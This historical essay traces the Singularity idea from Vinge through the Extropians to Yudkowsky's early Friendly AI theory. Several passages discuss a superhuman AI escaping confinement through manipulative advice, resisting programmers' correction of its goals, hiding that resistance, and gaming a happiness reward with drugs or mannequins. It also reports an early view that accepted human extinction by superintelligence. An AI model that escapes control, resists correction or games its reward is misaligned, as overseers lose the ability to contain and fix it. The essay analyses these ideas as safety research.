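The phrase refers to the biologist Gunther Stent, whose 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age* predicted an end to progress. Vinge imagined that if computers became very powerful but nothing ever "woke up", people would probably see the result as a golden age, and progress would end. He noted that Stent himself had said the development of a greater-than-human intelligence would upset his prediction. On Vinge's definition, cheap energy, long lives and very fast economic growth would not amount to a Singularity, even together. This distinguishes the Singularity from accelerating change,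 which requires no new kind of mind. Vinge went further in the interview with Orban and said that progress too fast for people to understand probably would not happen without smarter-than-human minds.

Vinge's 1993 wording is not entirely consistent, however. He first identified superhumanity as the essence of the Singularity, but a few pages later he wrote that the "intellectual runaway" was the essence. He evidently expected the first to lead to the second, but it might not. A laboratory might build a mind that is superior to any human in every respect and find that this mind cannot design a better one. The Singularity would then have happened according to Vinge's first statement but not his second.

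### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind, weak and strong, which are unrelated to Kendiukhov's weak and strong singularities. Weak superhumanity is a humanlike mind that runs much faster. Strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind, which more speed would not produce. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of "doggy living", would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow the Singularity.

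Vinge's argument against confinement needed only the weak kind of superhuman intelligence. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could confine superhuman machines with physical barriers or rules, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, able to communicate only through a narrow channel with masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of thought for the prisoner would take about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Over some years, Vinge argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to open the door. The masters could ignore all advice, but then they would have no reason to keep the prisoner.

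Vinge objected to built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, for a different reason. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition between people would therefore favour the more dangerous models. He did not argue that such rules were impossible to write or that a clever machine would break them. The version in *Whole Earth Review*, published the following winter, keeps this argument but drops a wistful passage about the Asimov dream of a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities. The argument assumes that making a machine safe makes it less able, for which Vinge gave no evidence. This assumption is most plausible for rules that forbid a machine to do things it would otherwise do. A mind whose own aims were benign would not need to give up any ability, and Vinge's remark about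 kinder minds built from scratch suggests that he thought such a mind was possible.

Competition was also why Vinge thought nobody could prevent the Singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This is a good argument against a ban in one country. Vinge also applied it to a world in which every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". The argument is weaker there because he did not discuss whether frightened governments might agree on a ban and enforce it together. He did write that small things start avalanches, and that people could still choose initial conditions that made the result less hostile to them.

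### How unknowable is the aftermath?

That advice is useful only if people can foresee something about the results, but Vinge repeatedly said, in varying words, that the world after the Singularity would be beyond human understanding.

| Year | Text | What lies beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Omni column | "far beyond our understanding" |
| 1986 | *Marooned in Realtime* | "beyond our intelligence" |
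| 1993 | NASA paper | "a greater unknown" |
| 1995 | Wired interview | "completely unknowable" |
| 1998 | Reply to critics | "qualitatively less understandable" |
| 2003 | Blaschke interview | "intrinsically unknowable" |
| 2007 | Long Now talk | "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm" |

Even so, the 1993 paper contains detailed guesses about the world after the Singularity. Strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate far faster than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, so a self might grow or shrink to fit the problem. Human-level minds might survive as specialized components of larger ones, some with a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital today. Someone who lived for thousands of years without growing mentally would end up "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". Vinge suggested that the ethics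 of that world might begin with a rule he remembered from Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors."

The phrase "completely unknowable" in the 1995 interview is better read as meaning that people might foresee some general features of the new world without being able to follow what its inhabitants think or want. If it meant that nobody can say anything about the aftermath, it would contradict the guesses above and the prediction that the human era will end. The goldfish comparison supports the milder reading, since a goldfish might learn when food arrives without understanding why anyone keeps fish. So does the black hole as Vinge recalled it in 2012, since physicists outside a black hole can still measure its mass, electric charge and spin.

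Vinge accepted roughly this reading when critics pressed him in 1998. In his reply, he reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of further technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also conceded that his conjectures were not consistent with one another, which he thought natural for scenarios. In a later message he said that he liked speculation about the post-human world, and his two points did not restrict what form that world could take. Hanson concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he still liked to use the word.

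Vinge was still using the stronger wording in the 2003 interview, so the softer wording of 1998 was not a lasting change of mind. He mostly used the strong phrases in short definitions for general audiences, and added qualifications where he had to defend the claim. In his 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he accepted that the strong version makes long-term thinking about a Singularity future impractical "almost by definition", and discussed futures without one instead.

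Vinge also gave a definition that avoids the difficulty. In *time will tell*, an interview with Marshall, he described the Singularity as "the rise of superhuman intelligence via technology". This leaves open whether anyone could understand what came next. It would still be a Singularity if people became more intelligent along with their machines and found the new world perfectly clear.

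## The Singularity becomes a cause, 1989 to 2000

### Early uses by other writers

In April 1989 the magazine Analog published "The Gentle Seduction", a short story by Marc Stiegler that gave Vinge's word a different meaning. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a passage that describes the Singularity as a future time when technology will change so quickly that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". The passage credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", as if they were two people. It defines the Singularity by the speed of change and leaves out the superhuman mind, which Vinge considered essential.

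On this definition, the date of the Singularity depends on who is trying to keep up. The heroine is an ordinary woman who accepts new technology a little at a time. According to WordDisk's *Marc Stiegler*, people in the story will more readily swallow a pill that repairs a bad back than one that installs a computer in the forehead. Leveau-Vallier (2016), in *The Gentle Seduction*, notes that each invention worries her until she tries it. Many others lack the mental strength to survive the Singularity, but she has a firm sense of who she is and survives. Her experience is closer to Moravec's plan to "ride that curve" than to that of Vinge's goldfish.

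The dictionary's other citations from the 1990s show how quickly the word spread. In 1994 the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* was already mocking enthusiasts, describing an "illness" whose sufferers talked excitedly about the Singularity and thought it pointless to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics. A passage in Ken MacLeod's 1996 novel *The Stone Canal* looks forward to the day when people "control the Singularity", as they learned to control fire. In his 1997 book *The Spike*, Damien Broderick expected an unprecedented upheaval around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2030.

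### The Extropians

The first organized group to take up the Singularity was the Extropians, mostly libertarian technological optimists who hoped to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. Max More and T. O. Morrow printed 50 copies of the first issue of their magazine, Extropy, in 1988. *The Extropian Creed* describes how the magazine led to an e-mail list in 1991 and a conference in 1994. The Extropians used "extropy", their opposite of entropy, as a loose measure of intelligence, energy, growth and similar things. The Observer (1995) reported that members had their own handshake and greeting ("Upward and Outward!"), and that some had taken new names. More was born Max O'Connor, and another prominent member called himself Mark Plus.

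The Extropians did not agree on what the Singularity was. A lexicon compiled in the early 1990s and reissued by More (2001) defines it as the point or short period when humanity's "self-guided evolutionary development" speeds up so much that "nothing beyond that time can reliably be conceived". This combines Stiegler's speed with Vinge's prediction horizon, and the entry credits Vinge. It lists AI as one of several causes, along with nanotechnology (building machines to atomic precision) and uploading (transferring a human mind to a computer).

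Hibbert, Eder and colleagues give another definition in the group's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*. They start from the same loop between population and technology that Alexander later saw in von Foerster's equation, but they expect physical limits such as the speed of light to slow this growth eventually. They therefore define the Singularity as the time when progress is fastest, which is "singular" because it happens only once. Nothing becomes infinite or breaks down at that point, and people might recognize it only afterwards, when progress has slowed. They acknowledge that Vinge defines the term differently.

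The FAQ reports that the most common guess for the date was about 2035 and supports it with a calculation. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 1,000 connections that can fire at most 1,000 times a second, which gives 10^17 bits a second. In 1998, the cost of hiring one engineer would buy about 100 personal computers, which together processed about 2 × 10^12 bits a second. The brain processed 50,000 times as many, a gap of nearly 16 doublings. At two years per doubling, the computers would catch up around 2030. The result depends heavily on assuming that every connection fires at its maximum rate. If the average were 10 times a second, the date would be about 13 years earlier.

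"Singularitarian" also came from this group. In a glossary entry posted to the e-mail list, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that Mark Plus defined the word in 1991 to mean "one who believes the concept of a Singularity", though the wording is Yudkowsky's, from ten years later. In an earlier text he had quoted, without naming its author, a definition of a Singularitarian as someone who "advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history". Advocating an idea goes further than believing it, so the later change from believer to activist may have been smaller than the glossary suggests.

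### "Staring into the Singularity"

Yudkowsky came across the idea of the Singularity in a library copy of Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, in the postscript to "Bookworm, Run!". In a message called *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled thinking first that Vinge was right, and then that he had found his own life's work. Some months later, at seventeen, he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity" online.

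Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay to other enthusiasts on 18 November. It was meant to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Yudkowsky had made a goal of an event that Vinge expected and partly feared. Within two weeks, members of the list were discussing a form letter to publicize the idea. In a reply, Twirlip of Greymist (1996) quoted Yudkowsky's advice to avoid the word "Extropian" where possible, because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". Twirlip was less sure, and suggested that "Singularity" might be a poetic term, no more accurate than "sunrise".

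Yudkowsky revised the essay several times. A commenter on LessWrong's *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* could find no copy older than 2000, but Hanson quoted its best-known argument in 1998, in a debate preserved in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). The argument starts from the observation that computer speed doubles about every two years, while the people who design computers think no faster. Around 2035, by the essay's estimate, computers match human brains and take over the design work. Their first doubling of speed takes two years. The next needs another two years of thought, but they now think twice as fast, so it takes one calendar year. The one after that takes six months. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

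| Doublings since human level | Speed (human = 1) | Time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 1 | 2 | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 | 6 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.4 days |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2 minutes |

This is hyperbolic growth, and it has a true finite-time singularity in 2039, but only if every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each doubling took 50% more thought than the last, speed would still become infinite, but after eight years instead of four. If each took twice as much, every doubling would take two calendar years, and growth would remain exponential. Delays that faster thinking can't shorten would also prevent the singularity. For example, if it always took three months to build a factory for the next chip, speed could grow at most 16-fold in a year.

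### Hanson's symposium on Vinge

In 1998 Hanson tried to get people to examine the Singularity critically. He thought conversations about it ranged too widely to test any one claim, so he asked for comments on Vinge's version alone. Hanson (1998) wrote in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* that he had invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each, and that 13 had done so. Vinge would answer them, and anyone could then join a two-week discussion on the Extropians' e-mail list. The invitees included Good, Moravec, Drexler and Stent, whose ideas Vinge had discussed or built on, as well as Yudkowsky.

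One objection was that greater intelligence need not make the future unforeseeable. Hanson had reasoned about posthuman life from general principles of selection and evolution, and the programmer Hal Finney supported this approach with a comparison to insects. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but its instinct to fly away from large animals often saves it from human hands. Lice and cockroaches have done very well among humans, and their simple models of us work for the few things that matter to them. People might likewise predict some aspects of superhuman behaviour without understanding the thoughts behind it. The comparison shows that partial prediction is possible, but it may be too optimistic, since insects had millions of years to adapt to large animals and many species died out.

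Once Vinge had softened his claim that the future was unknowable, Hanson turned to speed. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had argued that the world economy has a slow and a fast mode of growth. People's impatience limits investment in the slow mode, while only the world's total wealth limits it in the fast mode. Historical trends suggested a change to the fast mode in about 150 years. A new technology could bring that change sooner only if it greatly raised the return on investment.

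Vinge replied that computers can run simulations faster than brains can, and that the speedup would probably look nearly vertical compared with the human era. Hanson objected that economic growth had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become enormously faster over the past century without much effect on growth. Finney answered that computers still supplied only a tiny share of the world's thinking, but would supply most of it within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then the economy might double only every two years. That would be growth of about 41% a year, far beyond anything in history but much slower than Vinge's hard takeoff. Hanson's evidence shows that processor speed alone does not determine growth, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen once machines could do research without people.

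Hanson called Yudkowsky's halving argument the closest thing he had seen to a coherent case for explosive growth, but he criticized it. The number of people had tripled since 1930, and the number working on computer hardware had also risen, but he saw no matching fall in doubling times. He doubted that the doubling time would halve if the industry doubled its research staff the following year. This objection does not quite answer Yudkowsky's argument, in which each researcher thinks faster. Adding a second researcher may lead to duplicated work or waiting for results, which doubling one researcher's speed avoids.

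Damien Sullivan, another participant, made the better objection that engineers already used computers to lay out and simulate new chips, so the essay was wrong to assume that "constant, unenhanced" minds had produced past progress. Each generation of chips helped people design the next, yet growth had remained only exponential. This suggests that each doubling was harder than the one before. If so, doubling times might not halve after 2035 either.

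Yudkowsky conceded that he had written the passage to illustrate positive feedback and did not consider it a technical argument or a plausible scenario. He also conceded that nothing justified an endless series of doublings, and that the passage ignored nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. He still expected a sudden Singularity because he believed he could build a superhuman AI within five years, given computing power equal to a human brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. This prediction rested on his confidence and included no assumptions that Hanson could check.

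### Whose Singularity?

In his final answer to Hanson, Vinge allowed for a hard takeoff, a soft one or no Singularity at all. He thought the gentlest version was the one in Gregory Stock's book *Metaman*, in which people and machines gradually merge into a global superorganism. He recalled that someone in the audience at the 1982 panel had said this version happened centuries ago. Sullivan similarly argued in the discussion that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, so the firms and markets that produce it are already superhuman in a sense.

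Hanson wrote "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that big changes would come with superhumans. He complained that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about when this would happen and how fast. The complaint was partly fair, because Vinge had given only brief reasons for expecting rapid change. But the discussion separated Vinge's definition from his forecast. A person could accept that superhuman intelligence would make the world harder to understand and still expect the change to be gradual, as Hanson did.

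Vinge also explained why he preferred "singularity" to "horizon". He agreed that someone who became superhuman might see only a horizon that moved with them. But "horizon" suggested to him that the same person would continue through the change, which he doubted. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. The child includes the embryo, but he did not think "horizon" fit such a transformation.

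Yudkowsky rejected Hanson's approach of starting from Vinge's definition. In a message of September 1998, he wrote that Vinge had "noticed" the Singularity, not invented it, and that he himself was asking about "Earth's Singularity". Hanson had wanted to discuss Vinge's version to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky treated the Singularity the way scientists treat a comet or a disease, which they can argue about without first agreeing on every detail because they can point to it. Nobody can point to an event that has not happened, so only a description can determine which event people are talking about, and the descriptions differed. When Yudkowsky said that Moravec and Drexler were also "Strong Singularitarians", Hanson asked whether they all meant the same thing by it.

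Yudkowsky saw the difficulty too. Near the end of the discussion he posted a parody of it in biblical language. The Singularity appears to a mathematician, a nanotechnologist and an economist, and each describes it in terms of his own field. Yudkowsky included himself as a "cognitive engineer" who loved intelligence and therefore "exalted the Singularity above all other things".

### The Singularitarian Principles

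By 2000 Yudkowsky was trying to build a movement. In a passage quoted by the Alignment Forum, he later wrote that he had asked Mark Plus for "ownership of the word" *singularitarian* and received it. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology, "and who works to that end". The new definition required action as well as belief, and he proposed a rough scale on which a person who helped when the chance arose scored 25% and one who planned and created opportunities scored 80%.

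Whatever their religious beliefs, Singularitarians also had to treat the Singularity as a natural event that people would cause with technology, and they had to want it for everyone. Someone who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind would be trying to cause a Singularity but would not be a Singularitarian, just as a person who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian.

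The definition covered even people who used "Singularity" to mean very fast technological progress, and Yudkowsky argued that such differences should hardly affect what a Singularitarian did. This is doubtful, because someone who mainly wanted rapid economic growth would have good reasons to fund many technologies other than AI. Yudkowsky himself cared about the distinction elsewhere. In March 2000 Dr. Dobb's Journal, a magazine for programmers, printed a letter from him, which he reposted the next year (Yudkowsky 2001). He complained that people now often used "Singularity" for the pace of change and its graphs, which he said was not the word's historical meaning. His own essay had probably encouraged the confusion with its doubling times and infinite computing power.

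The *Principles* set the goal of creating the Singularity as fast as possible. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead inevitably to a short, planet-wide war. He thought someone would sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people could choose only which came first. He also wanted to avoid delay because about 150,000 people died every day, and he hoped his four grandparents, all still alive, would live to see the Singularity. He opposed bans, even on nanotechnology, because he thought they would leave research to terrorists and rogue states and would soon spread to AI.

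This case for haste depends on a superintelligence being good, or at least better than the alternatives. Yudkowsky recalled once being sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", and he still thought this was probably true. He was less sure that a superintelligence's ethics would look like kindness to us. He wrote that if superintelligences broke people up for their atoms, perhaps they would be right, and people who understood the issues well enough would agree. He called the extreme case, in which any superintelligence would certainly exterminate humanity, the "Shiva-Singularity". He thought even this might be a goal everyone could share, because dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age.

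He based this trust on a view of moral progress. He thought nearly everyone in the past, including his younger self, had been wrong about deep questions because they had not yet thought of the relevant arguments, and that a greater mind would discover more of them. This is a good reason to doubt present moral opinions, but it does not show that a machine would act on the right ones. A person can understand an argument for helping strangers and still not care about them. Good had made human survival depend on a docile machine. Yudkowsky relied instead on the machine having a conscience, but did not explain how it would acquire one. In the surviving text, which he revised in April 2001, he adds that the "invention of Friendly AI" had made things more complicated. The original version of January 2000 may have been more confident.

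### The Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence began in July 2000, according to a note in Yudkowsky's strategy document *The Plan to Singularity*. Its original purpose was to hasten the Singularity. That September, members of the movement were still arguing about what to call themselves. Some had asked for a vote between "Singularitarians" and "Singularians", and one correspondent suggested "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky (2000) replied, "This is not a cult", and said he had no authority over any other Singularitarian. In another message that evening, he added that neither his opinion nor Vinge's mattered unless it was right.

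The *Plan* distinguished the movement's goal from what it called the "old definition" of the Singularity, under which any greater-than-human intelligence was enough. The Singularitarians wanted at least one such mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe, so a superhuman machine confined to a sealed laboratory would not have satisfied them. Vinge had thought that enhancing human intelligence would probably be easier than building a superhuman AI, but the *Plan* argued the opposite. It set a target date of 2010 and said that 2005 would be better.

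## Friendly AI is coined and given a technical meaning, 2000 to 2003

### From "friendly" to "Friendly"

The term "Friendly AI" originated on the Extropians' e-mail list in September 2000, two months after the Singularity Institute began. Members already used "friendly" in its ordinary sense. In March 1999 Yudkowsky wrote there that it was "by no means certain" that superintelligent AIs would be "any more hostile or less friendly" than superintelligent humans. On 5 September 2000, in a discussion of why an AI would want to be friendly to people, he twice wrote "friendly AI" in lower case. Nine days later he capitalized it, announcing that he needed to write "a Webpage specifically about Friendly AI". No earlier capitalized use has turned up, though one may exist. That October Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the institute, still used lower case when he mentioned a talk Yudkowsky had given on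 "friendly AI", and Yudkowsky wrote "Friendly AI" in his reply.

A year and a half earlier, Yudkowsky had seen little need for such a term. In March 1999 he wrote that with enough superintelligence, he and another list member would arrive "at the same truth no matter what ideas we started out with". If every sufficiently intelligent mind discovers the same moral truth and acts on it, the goals programmers give an AI make no lasting difference. He still thought this possible in September 2000, when he wrote that if objective morality exists, an AI's initial goals "will get junked anyway".

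But Yudkowsky had begun to plan for the possibility that there is no objective morality, in which case a superintelligence's goals could come only from its makers or from accidents of its design. In the message that introduced the capital letter, he said he now believed, unlike two years earlier, that programmers could give an AI default goals to follow if there turned out to be no "meaning of life". This precaution makes sense for someone unsure whether morality is objective, because well-chosen goals do little harm if the machine later replaces them with better ones, and matter a great deal if it keeps them. By November he admitted to having been "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had taken "objective morality as the default assumption". He no longer relied on objective morality to make a superintelligence good, though he had not refuted it.

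The web page grew into a book. Yudkowsky (2001) reported in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* that he had planned a small section of a longer paper, but after eight months the section was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper. He circulated this draft in April 2001, and the institute launched the finished version on 15 June.

### What counts as Friendly

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition also covers far more advanced systems. It concerns what an AI does, so a Friendly AI need not feel anything like friendship. Yudkowsky ruled out designs that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information, because they would eventually fail. He also advised designers to assume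 that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

Yudkowsky justified these demands by comparing the designer of a Friendly AI to the engineer of a toll bridge. A cautious person forecasting the bridge's revenue would assume half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer would plan for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. The AI's designer should likewise plan for an AI that becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours, has its own nanotechnology and can hide its thoughts. Yudkowsky assumed a rapid takeoff partly as a safety margin, but he also considered it the most likely outcome. He added that the designer should assume the programmers "make fundamental philosophical errors". Much of the design follows from this assumption, because an AI that preserved its programmers' errors would not be safe.

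Yudkowsky's usual summary of Friendly behaviour included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". The word "involuntary" matters most because, under what he called volition-based Friendliness, an AI should not harm or alter people against their will, should try to prevent such harm, and should otherwise try to fulfil people's requests. He thought this would settle many moral questions by leaving them to the individual. For example, a person could choose to live, and probably to die, without interference from anyone.

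Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulties with a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Its characters live in a virtual society where nobody can intervene in a citizen's mind without consent, so a citizen who goes mad may suffer for thousands of years, too damaged to ask for help. In his annotations, Yudkowsky asked how the society defines consent and whether the citizen could have authorized help in advance. Respect for volition does not answer these questions, because they are about what counts as a person's will. He thought a fully Friendly AI would have to be able to handle any ethical question a human could.

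### The warning against human motives

The name "Friendly" suggests a person with a kind temperament, an impression Yudkowsky was anxious to avoid. In the discussion of September 2000, a list member called Zero Powers imagined being the AI and finding human problems too "puny" to deserve attention. Yudkowsky replied that this was how Zero Powers would feel, as an evolved human. Another member, Michael Lorrey, expected an AI to recognize its debt to its creators and work for them to earn more autonomy. Yudkowsky called this "seriously over-anthropomorphic" because Lorrey had not explained why the AI would want autonomy.

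The warning therefore applied to hopes as well as fears. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the institute's short introduction, argues that people who expect a machine to feel resentment build restraints against a tendency it does not have, while people who expect it to have human decency or common sense fail to build those traits in. In humans, these traits come from complex brain mechanisms that evolved, and they will not appear in source code by themselves.

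An AI without human emotions might still resist its makers. Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, argued that any intelligent system might rebel if others obstructed its goals, whatever it felt. "Precisely," Yudkowsky answered. He expected a machine whose goal was to be friendly to humans to free itself from their interference without removing the humans themselves. For a young AI with a flawed goal, the obvious obstacle would be a programmer who wanted to correct that goal.

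### How to correct a goal

Later that month, in *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked the list how programmers who find an error in an early AI's goals could get the AI to let them fix it, when any change would interfere with the goals it already has. As a bonus problem, he asked how they might notice an AI that had realized it must protect its goals in secret. He did not accept special-purpose patches, because nobody could think of a patch for every problem in advance.

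The 2001 book divided the task of building a Friendly AI into three parts:

- **Content** is what the AI needs in order to make a particular decision correctly.
- **Acquisition** is its ability to learn what is Friendly.
- **Structure** is what makes it want to learn this.

Yudkowsky thought acquisition was probably harder than structure, but that structure was the problem unique to Friendly AI, because an AI intelligent enough to need Friendliness would already be good at learning. He called content "the icing on the cake" because a machine that wanted to learn could recover from mistakes in it. A superintelligence without the right structure might understand human morality perfectly but not act on it.

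*What is Friendly AI?* explains the structure by starting with an ordinary belief:

1. A programmer types "the sky is blue".
2. The AI notes that the programmer typed this, estimates how likely the programmer is to know, and assigns a probability to the hypothesis that the sky is blue.
3. The next day the programmer says that the sky is purple at night.
4. The AI knows that people notice and correct their own mistakes. It also knows that it believed in a blue sky only because the programmer said so. It therefore lets the new statement override the old one.
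5. Later it can test and refine the belief with a camera, and learn about clouds.

A simpler program would store "the sky is blue" as a fact with no record of where it came from, and the programmers would have to change the entry by hand.

The introduction then applies the same process to a goal, using the example of an AI that has been painting cars green in a factory that now wants them red. If the AI's final goal is to paint cars green, it will resist the change because it predicts that accepting it would mean no more green cars. Suppose instead that its goal is to paint the cars whatever colour its programmers intend, and that green was only its best guess. The new instruction is then evidence about the goal. If the AI now considers it 95% likely that the programmers want red, the change is an improvement by its own standard.

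| The AI's final goal | Expected successes if it keeps painting green | Expected successes if it switches to red |
|---|---|---|
| Green cars | 1,000 | 0 |
| Cars in the intended colour | 50 | 950 |

Yudkowsky called this approach external reference semantics. The AI treats its goal as a description of something outside itself, and that description may be wrong, just as a belief about the sky may be. Programmers have to build in this uncertainty early, because an AI that considered its goal correct by definition would resist being made uncertain. *What is Friendly AI?* compares the danger to the Y2K bug, which would have been trivial to prevent but was very expensive to fix.

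The scheme works only while the AI thinks that its programmers know something it does not. If it became 95% sure that they really wanted green and had misspoken, the second row of the table would be reversed and it would resist. The analogy with the sky is also imperfect, because an AI can use a camera to check the sky's colour but not to check which goal is right.

### Reasons and causes

Yudkowsky proposed shaper/anchor semantics to address this difficulty. Shapers are the influences behind moral judgements, including the principles people use to choose between moralities, such as consistency and lack of bias. Anchors are particular judgements that the programmers supply, and the AI can use them to infer the shapers. An AI that knew why its programmers valued something could notice when they had applied their own reasons badly.

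Yudkowsky illustrates the idea in his book with an imaginary planet whose inhabitants are bitterly divided over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties ultimately want fewer accidents, and each believes that its own side is safer. Suppose a programmer from one party tells a traffic-control AI to keep cars on the right. If the AI also learns the reason for the instruction, it can count accidents to find out which side is safer, instead of inheriting any mistake the programmer made. This works because the two parties disagree only about a fact, and counting accidents would not settle a disagreement about what matters. Yudkowsky conceded that he could not think of an interesting real issue that people had argued entirely as a question of fact.

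Causal validity semantics concerns how a goal got into the machine. The AI models the process that created it, including its programmers and what they meant to do. If a programmer mistypes a number, the wrong number is as much a part of the AI as anything else, but an AI that understands its code as an attempt to carry out an intention can recognize the mistake. In the sky example, this is the step where the AI realizes that its belief depends entirely on the programmer's word.

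Yudkowsky hoped this self-correction would extend to his own theory. If a later researcher wrote a book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, with a better design and a completely different philosophy, a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would redesign itself to match it.

### Asimov's laws and Good's docile machine

Asimov's 1942 laws of robotics work very differently. Under them, a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm, must obey people unless this conflicts with the first law, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the first two. Yudkowsky called such laws "a really, really bad idea" for AI in July 1999, before he had a theory of Friendly AI to replace them.

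In the terms of Yudkowsky's 2001 book, Asimov's laws supply content without structure. Yudkowsky saw the appeal of an absolute rule against killing, since any exception might become a loophole. But he asked whether a doctor is unfriendly if he gives a lethal injection to a dying patient who requests it with informed consent. If programmers decided that the doctor was not unfriendly and tried to amend the first law, a robot bound by that law would have no reason to accept the change, and would resist it if it expected people to die as a result. Versenyi had raised a related objection in 1974, in a passage quoted by lukeprog, that Asimov's laws would not work unless the robot also had "an almost infinite knowledge" of what is good or bad for people. Yudkowsky's design was meant to let the machine acquire that knowledge for itself.

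Good had hoped for a docile machine that would tell people how to control it, but Yudkowsky rejected the idea of control. He argued that a programmer decides what an AI will desire, unlike a slavemaster, who controls someone who already has desires. He wanted an AI that "can be trusted to recover from any mistakes made by the programmers". In the book's ideal case, it would do the right thing even if every programmer was wrong about what that was. This would protect humanity from the programmers' errors, which a docile machine would not. But people who saw a machine overrule all its builders would find it very hard to tell whether it understood more than they did or had gone wrong.

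### Hibbard's alternative

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, also rejected Asimov's approach. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wrote that laws are always ambiguous, and that he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed giving machines emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines as their basic values. These machines would learn through reinforcement learning, with human happiness rewarding whatever behaviour had produced it.

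Hibbard saw some of the dangers, including that a machine that maximized average happiness might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people. If three people rate their happiness at 9, 9 and 3, the average rises from 7 to 9 if the third one dies. He therefore modeled the machines on a mother who values each of her children and helps where she is needed most. He also wanted the machines to have no interests of their own. He expected voters to support a legal requirement that machines love all humans, just as they support safety regulations for cars.

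Politics was also central to his objections to the institute's plans. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, published in May 2003, Hibbard (2003) argued that corporations and governments would own the most powerful AIs and give them their own values, such as profit and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force these owners to protect everyone's interests. He also objected that the institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous standards, so a wealthy organization could define them to suit itself. He made a similar complaint about the book's final definition of Friendliness, which required the AI to separate what all humans share from how they vary and from individual personality, and to derive a form of altruism from the first two. He argued that only a superintelligence could do this, and that the book did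 not say which values would guide the AI until then.

Yudkowsky conceded much of the technical criticism. He called his theory "confessedly incomplete" and agreed that it would not be finished until it specified how to teach the AI. He thought the political criticism missed the point, because few people would destroy the world on purpose and the real danger was an accident. Since nobody yet knew how to give an AI any particular values, he said, people who argued over which values to choose were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

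Both dangers could be real, since a company might want the wrong thing and might also fail to get what it wants. Hibbard was right that large organizations, rather than individual researchers, would own the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone who truly understood how to build a moral mind would use that knowledge for something "so small and mean". He no longer assumed that greater understanding would make a machine good, but he still assumed something similar about its builders.

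Yudkowsky also challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would help, and Hibbard drafted one within days. It would require any learning machine that could perform more than a set number of operations per second, perhaps 10^15, to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. He suggested government inspectors, treaties like those on weapons, and chips that would stop working in large clusters without a certificate. A single data-centre chip can now exceed his threshold, so the number would have needed frequent revision. Hibbard acknowledged that professionals would have to refine the details. His main point was that the public should consent to the Singularity through elected governments.

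### The smiling faces

Yudkowsky attacked the draft regulation the same day. He wrote that a machine rewarded for happy faces and voices would be satisfied by "euphoride", a drug that made people happy, or by "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work until it was powerful enough to replace people with the mannequins. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would develop a richer idea of happiness that included family, freedom and useful work, just as babies begin by responding to warmth and milk and end up loving their mothers. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

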